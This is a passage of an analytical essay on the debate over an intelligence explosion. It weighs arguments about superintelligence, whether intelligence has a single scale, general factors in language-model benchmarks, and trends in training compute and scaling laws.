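Some people had feared this before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at high energies. Häggström replied that physicists had given strong arguments for why the probability was small, and cited Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. In 2008 they had asked what would happen if the collider made microscopic black holes that did not evaporate. Cosmic rays have been striking stars with even greater energies for billions of years. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap black holes produced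 in this way, and dangerous ones would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see old stars of both kinds. Häggström thought the AI sceptics had no comparable argument, only "an intuitive hunch".

Dubhashi asked whether one has to compute the probability of every crazy scenario before saying that other things are more pressing. He then agreed that superintelligence was a logical possibility and asked Häggström, "But where is your evidence?" So he wanted evidence for H2 but did not think he had to provide any for H1.

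His question about crazy scenarios deserved a better answer than it got. Nobody can investigate every imaginable disaster, so people have to dismiss most of them quickly. But dismissing one involves a rough judgement about its probability. There were also reasons to consider superintelligence in particular. Good had proposed a mechanism for it, Dubhashi accepted that it was possible, and DeepMind's founders had openly set out to build general AI.

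After the post appeared, Dubhashi wrote on Facebook that simplistic talk of self-improving systems showed no understanding of where AI currently was. Häggström answered that such arguments concern what might happen after a breakthrough, possibly a distant one. A commenter on the blog objected that recent progress in AI would then be irrelevant too. This objection is reasonable, because if everything depends on an unknown idea, neither the weaknesses of the systems of 2017 nor AlphaGo's victory is good evidence about superintelligence either way. Häggström, however, told the commenter that he had no strong opinion on which hypothesis was true. Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, had likewise criticised a sceptic's reasoning without trying to show that an intelligence explosion was likely.

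### Dubhashi's answer

Häggström and Dubhashi both contributed to a conference in Gothenburg in June 2017. In his keynote abstract, *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (2017), Häggström asks whether humans can assume they will stay in control once machines surpass them in general intelligence. Dubhashi answered the blog post in a short paper.

Dubhashi (2017), in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, agreed that H1 and H2 were symmetrical, but only because both were too vague to be given meaningful probabilities. He rejected starting each at 50%. He also dismissed surveys on the question as collections of gut feelings, because respondents had no meaningful evidence to weigh. That undercuts his February article with Lappin, which cited the opinion of most leading AI researchers in their favour. Dubhashi added that active researchers should count for more than armchair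 philosophers, but it's hard to see why they should if there is no evidence to weigh.

He thought one could still ask for evidence, which would be different for each hypothesis. Technological progress would support H2, and arguments about fundamental limits could support H1, but he knew of no convincing limits. He was not persuaded by computational complexity, the theory of how much work different problems require, which Dietterich and Horvitz had used in 2015 to argue against runaway self-improvement. Dubhashi pointed out that self-driving cars had covered thousands of miles, although the theory classes closely related problems as intractable. Both can be true because such results usually concern the hardest cases, and a car doesn't need a perfect plan for the worst imaginable traffic.

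This was a substantial concession, because a fundamental limit could have ruled out an explosion altogether. Without one, Dubhashi had to rely on his other claim, that the AI of the day was very far from what H2 requires. But that claim also supports H1, since a technology can fail to arrive by 2100 simply because it is difficult. He was therefore wrong to look for support for H1 only in fundamental limits.

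Dubhashi's discussion of jobs creates another problem for his argument. He concludes that "no task will be immune to automation" because machine learning can pick up skills that people cannot write down as rules. Those tasks include designing AI systems, which is where Good's loop begins, so the remaining disagreement is about when machines will do it as well as people and how large the gains will be.

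Dubhashi preferred to work on the safety of systems already under development, such as self-driving cars. He quoted the biologist François Jacob, who thought modern science began when people replaced very general questions with more modest ones. Favoring modest questions is a sensible way to choose a research project, but it doesn't show that the general question has a reassuring answer.

### Can a risk be tiny and unquantifiable?

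In February, Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that the singularity's probability was difficult to estimate meaningfully, but that their arguments suggested it was "exceedingly small". Both claims can be true. An engineer may be unable to calculate the chance that a bridge will collapse this year and still know that it is tiny, because the bridge can carry ten times its usual traffic. Giddings and Mangano's argument works in a similar way. Such arguments need a reason that holds across all the cases that can't be calculated. Dubhashi and Lappin's reasons described the technology of one moment, so they could support a very low estimate only while that technology was unlikely to change much.

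Dubhashi's position in June is harder to defend. If nobody can give H2 a meaningful probability, nobody can call that probability exceedingly small. Yet he described the technological singularity as "only a very distant logical possibility". He could have argued that H2 is improbable on every sensible reading, but he would have had to show this for the whole period to 2100, with no fundamental limit to appeal to.

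He was right that vagueness is a problem. H2 concerns what technology could attain if progress continued unhampered, so if governments banned the research in 2050, H2 might be true even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. The word "singularity" is vaguer still, and a probability is not much use when specialists can't agree whether the event has already happened. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Four days later the University of Sydney (2026) published a denial by its experts. According to Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026), the computer scientist Yaniv Romano agreed with Altman that there was evidence for the claim.

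But the remedy is a better definition. Häggström's, which was better than most, covered machines that vastly exceed human abilities in general intelligence, including prediction, planning and optimisation across domains. People can argue about "vastly" and still recognise clear cases. Decision-makers also usually can't wait for a precise probability. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which is sceptical of many claims about superintelligence, compares the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. Nobody can prove the answer in advance, but governments still have to make a judgement.

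### Unforeseen breakthroughs and different deadlines

The unanticipated spurts that Dubhashi and Lappin described make it hard to forecast confidently in either direction. Anyone confident that an intelligence explosion is not near has to believe that breakthroughs are rare or that many are still missing.

A toy model shows how much depends on the number missing. Suppose relevant breakthroughs arrive independently and at random, once every twenty years on average. The number that arrive in *t* years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m* = *t*/20, and the chance of getting at least *k* of them is

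1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!).

Starting from 2017, this gives:

| Breakthroughs still needed | Chance of all within 10 years | Chance of all by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 40% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 1% |

The twenty-year average is invented, and the model ignores the possibility that more computing power speeds up the search. If only one idea was missing, as Smith suspected, calling general AI remote would have been rash. If ten were missing, Dubhashi and Lappin would have been right to call it remote, even looking as far ahead as 2100. With three missing, success is very unlikely within ten years but likely by the end of the century, so each side could have been right about a different period.

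The two sides were sometimes discussing different periods. Dubhashi and Lappin qualified "exceedingly small" with "at least within the foreseeable future", but didn't say how long that was. Häggström took it to mean about a century and wrote his hypotheses accordingly. Dubhashi did not object to the date in his reply. He probably should have, since the state of AI in 2017 was much better evidence about the next decade than about the next 83 years.

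### Does equal treatment mean 50% each?

Häggström's post is about the burden of proof and does not propose giving each hypothesis 50%. Dubhashi was right that this would be a bad rule. If "superintelligence by 2030", "by 2050" and "by 2100" were each weighed against its denial, all three would get 50%. That would leave no chance of superintelligence arriving between 2030 and 2100.

Two hypotheses can face the same standard of evidence without starting from the same probability. In Bayesian terms, one updates the odds on H2 against H1 by asking how well each predicts the evidence:

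odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H2) / P(evidence | H1).

AI systems were narrow in 2017, as one would expect under H1. One would expect nearly the same if superintelligence were due in 2090, so the likelihood ratio for a late arrival is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If superintelligence were due by 2025, one would expect its predecessors to show some generality eight years earlier, so the ratio would be much lower, perhaps a fifth. The narrowness of AI in 2017 is therefore much stronger evidence against an early date than against a late one.

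How much each side has to prove depends on how much it claims. Anyone who calls the probability exceedingly small needs an argument for that, and so does anyone who calls an explosion likely. Smith and Häggström claimed only that nobody had ruled superintelligence out, which takes less evidence. A near-term intelligence explosion is a much more specific claim than H2. It adds an early date, a mechanism and a rapid pace, and each added condition can only lower the probability. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of self-improving agents quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on undersupported assumptions about growth. Even if he is right, H2 could still be true, because human researchers might reach superintelligence slowly.

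### Lappin's later position

Lappin returned to the subject in his book *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in June 2025. Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025) describes it as distinguishing imagined dangers from the real problems AI is creating. According to the publisher's announcement, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, he sets aside fears of superintelligent machines because they are not based on the engineering of current systems. He is more worried about the power of large technology companies, which produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022, while universities produced three. He wants international regulation of these companies, payment for copyright holders whose work trains AI, and preparation for widespread job losses. His priorities have broadened since 2017, but he still thinks superintelligence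 is a distraction.

His description of the technology has changed more. In *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, Lappin (2025) calls the transformer, the network design behind large language models, a significant breakthrough. Researchers at Google introduced it in June 2017, the same month as Dubhashi's paper. Lappin writes that transformers keep one architecture across a large range of tasks and can adapt to new ones with little additional training. He rejects the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely return their training data, citing novel proofs and new code for difficult problems. He also stresses that they cannot attend to whether their output is factually correct, so they often produce fluent text that is made up.

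In 2017, Lappin and Dubhashi argued against the singularity partly because recent advances in AI were all in narrow, specialised tasks. Lappin's 2025 article doesn't discuss superintelligence, but it describes transformers that apply what they learned in one domain to another. If AI's narrowness was a reason to call the probability of a singularity exceedingly small, this broadening is a reason to raise the estimate, even if these systems still fall well short of general intelligence.

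## Does an intelligence explosion require a single scale of intelligence?

Bundy's most important objection, in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, is that the singularity assumes a scale of intelligence, "rather like IQ", on which every animal species has its place and which AI is gradually climbing. He argues that no such scale exists. If he is right, it is unclear what "passing human level" means, or what it would mean for an explosion to start there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe the worry in terms of a graph of exponential growth, with time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Without an ordering of intelligences, there is nothing to plot on the second axis.

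### Squirrels, parrots and people

Bundy takes his alternative from Sloman, who has written about "the space of possible minds" since 1984. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this space contains the minds that evolved on Earth, minds that could have evolved but didn't, extraterrestrial minds, and every kind of AI that people might build. The 1995 paper that Bundy cites pairs a space of designs with a space of niches, or sets of requirements. A design can suit one niche well and another badly, so it makes little sense to ask how good a design is without specifying the niche.

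Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a similar case in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog, The Technium. He argues that if intelligence were one quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, but they can't. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also expects that a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

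The claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless goes too far, because some comparisons don't need a common scale. Whether a squirrel is cleverer than a parrot depends on how much weight one gives to finding acorns and to imitating speech. But a machine that beats people at memory, mathematics, planning, persuasion and every other ability being compared is more intelligent under any weighting. Superintelligence means an all-round lead of this kind.

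Such a machine might still be impossible to build, but Kelly's trade-off is a fairly weak reason to think so. A generalist machine can lose to specialist machines and still beat people, because engineers can keep adding memory and processors while human brains stay roughly as they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a better reason. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few humans would make, for as long as its architecture differs from ours. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. By the same reasoning, they warn sceptics not to treat one bizarre failure as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

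### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further than Bundy or Kelly in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He added that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings would achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does little for a factory.

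Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He responded to the argument from the theorem with the example of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss from the earlier ones: after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. In the situation the theorem describes, every sequence of tosses is equally likely, and the rule is useless because even a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next toss. But our universe has regularities, so the rule soon predicts almost as well as a forecaster who knew the bias from the start, and it also works for coins with a different bias.

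A person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails over and over, the rule's estimate approaches a one-third chance of heads, but a person spots the pattern and predicts each toss. Yudkowsky can therefore rank some problem-solvers by generality without a complete theory of intelligence. He chose examples in which each predictor can do nearly everything the previous one can, so they don't show how to compare a squirrel with a parrot. But an intelligence explosion could proceed along a sequence like his even if many other minds could not be compared.

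He thought the octopus example showed little. The part of the human brain that controls movement may well be too specialised to manage eight arms. But with a control panel, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon. Every mind needs some experience of its environment, but not necessarily decades of it.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what other designs could do. By Chollet's reasoning, humans would never have reached the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed the best humans.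 Its success refutes the general rule that human limits are also limits for machines. It is weaker evidence about science, because a Go program is given the exact rules and can play millions of practice games entirely on a computer.

Chollet's later remarks rely less on the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. A post on DEV Community quotes him describing intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into ability. The ratio has a best possible value, so improving it is like "making the ball rounder". But this ratio is still a single scale, only with a ceiling, and the argument then depends on how close humans already are to that ceiling. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves recursively but says that some other part then becomes the bottleneck. That may be true,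 but it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one-dimensional. Yudkowsky had also allowed for bottlenecks, guessing that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster.

### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn many abilities into one number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the following over every environment μ in the set E:

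Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
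- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Many abilities can therefore be combined into a single score, just as many prices can be combined into a price index.

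The difficulty is in choosing the weights. Suppose the only two environments take 10 and 20 bits to describe, so their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. Agent A earns 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. A wins by about 0.00059 to 0.00049. If a different reference computer can describe the second environment in only 8 bits, that environment's weight rises to 1/256 and B wins by about 0.0044 to 0.0006, even though neither agent has changed.

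Real applications of the formula would have both problems. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of reference computer can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the minimum. Nobody can compute K exactly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

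Leike and Hutter also prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for each agent some environment rewards its particular mistakes. This limits the idea of an all-round lead. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example of how a mistake can be rewarded. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note, but on the thirteenth he shoots anyone who answers "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might answer "No" to that one and survive.

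Chollet was therefore right that no mind is best at everything. A machine can have an all-round lead only within a limited set of tasks, such as the intellectual work that people value. That set is centred on humans, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will have the same bias. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Someone worried about machines overtaking scientists or generals has little reason to mind that animals still outperform machines at tasks such as finding acorns.

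### One ability that feeds on itself

Good's argument needs only one ability, designing machines, to feed back on itself. Chalmers made this explicit in 2010 by rebuilding the argument without the word "intelligence". He uses two abilities. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with more still. H is any ability that people care about for its own sake. Programming could be G and some kind of scientific reasoning could be H. The argument then runs:

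1. People can build a system whose G is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1.
2. From there on, any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system it can create.
3. So each generation can multiply G by at least δ, and after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.
4. A large enough increase in G will produce any given increase in H.
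5. So G and H will both rise far beyond human levels, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

If δ is 1.1, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If G must grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold, that growth takes 73 generations. The calculation needs a scale for G, and Chalmers admits that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. But a scale for one practical ability is much easier to find than a scale for all minds. One could measure, for instance, how much computing power a system's designs need to reach a fixed standard of performance.

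The argument depends mostly on step 2, which he calls the proportionality thesis. A parody of Good's argument shows why. A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion remarked that the reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people, and Chalmers developed the idea in his reply to commentators. A superteacher would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. One likely reason is that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and another is that pupils' brains have limits. So even when an ability can be used to improve itself, the improvement can taper off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment,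 which is a separate question from how many dimensions intelligence has.

The number of dimensions matters at step 4, which allows a weaker link between G and H than it seems to. If scientific reasoning (H) rose by one point each time programming ability (G) grew tenfold, a millionfold increase in G would add only six points to H. The conclusion would still be true in the long run, but it would hardly describe an explosion in science. Chalmers calls the correlation between abilities "a substantive open question". He also suggests that, even if it is weak, G may correlate better with the ability to create systems that have H, as when a machine that is bad at diagnosing diseases is very good at building one that diagnoses them well.

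### Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Researchers can check part of step 4 by comparing AI systems' scores on many tests. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, factor analysis and related methods can replace much of the table of scores with one number per model. The share of variance explained is the fraction of the variation in scores that this number accounts for. For example, if four tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the main component explains 85% of the variance.

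*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 language models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and favoured three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

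The research group Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in 2025 to compare models tested on different benchmarks. It gives each model one ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index assumes a single dimension of ability, so its existence is not evidence that ability has only one. Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for more than one dimension the same year and found a large general one and a second that he called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on the second dimension were good at working through long tasks as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

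These results count against the view that AI is a set of unrelated skills, but they are much weaker evidence that models have a single underlying general intelligence. In a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed all correlate, because older children are better at all three. Language models likewise vary widely in size and training cost, and those trained with more computing power and data tend to be better at most tasks. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also appear when tests draw on overlapping samples of many separate skills. There is also less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals.

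For step 4, the origin of the correlation is a bigger concern than the sample size. The abilities rose together under the training methods that people used. An AI system that redesigned its successors purely to write better code might break that pattern. The studies also mostly cover tests that a computer can mark, so they provide little evidence about political judgement or manual skill.

### What is left of the argument

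Bundy's objection defeats the argument that AI is climbing a single ladder of intelligence, from the mouse through the chimpanzee and the village idiot to Einstein. Doing well on an IQ test or beating a champion at Go doesn't show that a machine is near human level in general, and one can't extend a curve of "intelligence" into the future without saying what the curve measures. Anyone who argues from hardware in this way also needs to explain why operations per second should produce all the abilities in question.

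The objection does not rule out Good's loop, because the loop needs a scale only for the ability to design AI systems. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which creates a greater one in turn. He expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", with many new varieties of mind instead of one ever-greater intelligence. But if a machine became much better than people at designing AI, it could produce specialists in chemistry, law, persuasion and warfare one after another. Together they could outdo people in nearly every field, even if no two of them could be ranked on the same scale. Bundy's zoo of specialised machines could also grow explosively, provided that one of the machines was good enough at designing the others and that its improvements did not run into diminishing returns.

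## How much ability does extra computing power buy?

The hardware argument depended on the assumption that machines would become more intelligent as computing power grew. Dubhashi and Lappin replied that exponential growth in hardware is no reason to expect exponential growth in AI. In 2017, neither side had many measurements to cite. Researchers have since measured how fast the computing power used for AI has grown and how much a tenfold increase improves performance.

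### Faster growth than Moore's Law

Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32 in a decade. The computing power that goes into AI has grown far more. It is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or about 2.7 million-fold in a decade. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

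Epoch AI also attributed the growth since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, to three factors. The shares in the table are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth | Factor over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% | 31 |
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% | 190 |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 33% | 70 |

Chips improved at almost exactly the pace of Moore's Law, but faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. This weakens Dubhashi and Lappin's point that physics will eventually stop Moore's Law. If chips had stopped improving in 2018, the other two sources of growth would still have raised training compute about 2.6-fold a year, or 13,000-fold over a decade.

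Those sources also have limits, which look closer than the physical ones. If training runs started at three months and lengthened by a factor of 1.53 every year, they would last more than 17 years after a decade. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, it makes more economic sense to wait for better chips and methods before starting. Training time has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year, so if it stopped growing, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

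The other limit is money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $28 trillion in ten years, close to the annual output of the United States. Spending growth has to slow long before then, and would have to slow sooner if chips stopped getting cheaper. Dubhashi and Lappin were therefore right that exponential growth must end, though it will probably reach the limits of budgets before those of physics.

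Kurzweil forecast the growth of computing power per dollar, which he said was doubling about every year in 2001. Epoch AI finds that for AI chips it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. So hardware has improved more slowly than he forecast, but companies have more than made up the difference by spending more.

Growth in single training runs may already be slowing. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception. The largest run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum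 LessWrong, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the very largest ones could have exceeded the figure.

Total spending shows no such slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The size of one training run is now a poor measure of how much computing power a company uses, because much of that power goes into experiments and running finished models.

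### Five fields where people kept records

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses data on computing power and performance in five fields: chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Go programs since 1990, temperature forecasts by the US weather agency, entries in a protein-folding contest, and BP's offshore exploration wells. For each field, it plots performance against the logarithm of computing power and fits a straight line, whose slope is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

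| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10× computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather | Error three days ahead | 0.33 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | Successful wells | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

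On these lines, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Each tenfold increase gives a chess program about 242 more points, but takes ten times as many additional operations as the previous one.

If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves per turn, every extra move a program looks ahead multiplies its work by ten. Looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' width, depth and height takes eight times as much computation.

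Progress in these fields was nevertheless steady, because designers kept multiplying the computing power they used. Chess programs used 38% more each year, or about ten times more every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, they should have gained 34 points a year, and they actually gained 37.6.

The last column of the table probably overstates the effect of computing power. Chess algorithms improved over the same decades, and a straight line fitted to the data can't separate their effect from that of computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level several years later, using far more computing power.

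The claim that computing power causes the gains rests on experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for instance, run the same calculation for longer and check whether the forecast improves. Chess also provides an independent check. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 points, which is not far from 242.

The evidence on proteins and oil is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 protein-folding papers but could get computing-power figures for only five systems, one of which, AlphaFold 2, also had a new design. For oil, they had to drop three of the four companies they planned to study, leaving only BP. The BP estimate also has to separate the effect of computing power from that of drilling getting harder as companies use up the easy sites. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999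 and 2020. On the paper's figures, this would have raised the success rate by nearly 230 percentage points, while harder drilling would have lowered it by nearly 300. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the 43-point estimate can't hold across the whole period.

Whether the gains in chess are "linear" depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic: a player who is 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds, counting draws as half a win. A lead of 242 points gives odds of about four to one, or an expected score of 80%. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, which sounds like exponential growth. Chalmers's warning that an explosion on one scale can vanish on another applies here. The weather result doesn't have this problem, because forecast errors are measured in degrees. The average error of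 three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, after an enormous increase in computing power.

This evidence supports Dubhashi and Lappin's argument fairly well. Exponential growth in computing power did not make forecast errors shrink exponentially. But steady gains are enough to surpass human ability if they continue for long enough. By 2021 the best chess program had a rating 665 points above the highest any human has ever reached.

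How fast ability improves depends on how fast training compute grows. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If developers had to rely on faster chips alone, which improve by a factor of 1.41 a year, the same increase would take nearly seven years.

### The scaling law of 2022

Researchers have found a formula that relates the resources used to train a language model to the error that remains. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A model's overall loss is its average over a large body of text it wasn't trained on, and a lower loss means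 better prediction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss that the formula predicts.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
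- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because no amount of learning makes human writing fully predictable. Their estimate was 1.69.
- A and α describe the error that comes from the model's limited size. A (406.4) sets how large this error is, and α (0.34) how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text. Their values were 410.7 and 0.28.

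The last two terms of the formula add up to the reducible error, which more computing power can remove. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, since each token requires about six per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should raise N and D in equal proportion. Ten times the computing power therefore means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

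The table starts from Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusion, and applies the formula to 10 and 1,000 times its computing power.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the computing power | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 44 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
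| Error from limited text | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.062 |
| Reducible error | 0.247 | 0.175 | 0.088 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes 29% of the remaining reducible error, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. A thousandfold increase removes 64% in total. Training runs have already grown nearly a thousandfold. Chinchilla's took about 6 × 10²³ operations, and Grok 4's took roughly 850 times as many.

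The formula is now dated, and parts of it have not held up. It corrected a 2020 scaling law that favoured very large models trained on comparatively little text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that mistake to measurements taken early in training. Chinchilla used the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on about four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. By the formula, this change lowered the loss from 1.99 to 1.94, which is about four-fifths of the gain from ten times the computing power.

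*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructed the data behind that correction and disputed its fitted constants and confidence intervals. The new fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those constants, tenfold computing power removes 34% of the reducible error and a thousandfold removes 71%. Returns still diminish, but the estimate of how much error can never be removed has changed by 0.13, more than the gain from tenfold computing power in the table. These data therefore show only roughly how close models are to the lowest possible error.

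Developers have also moved away from the rule of thumb from the 2022 paper of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it's cheaper to run.

### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

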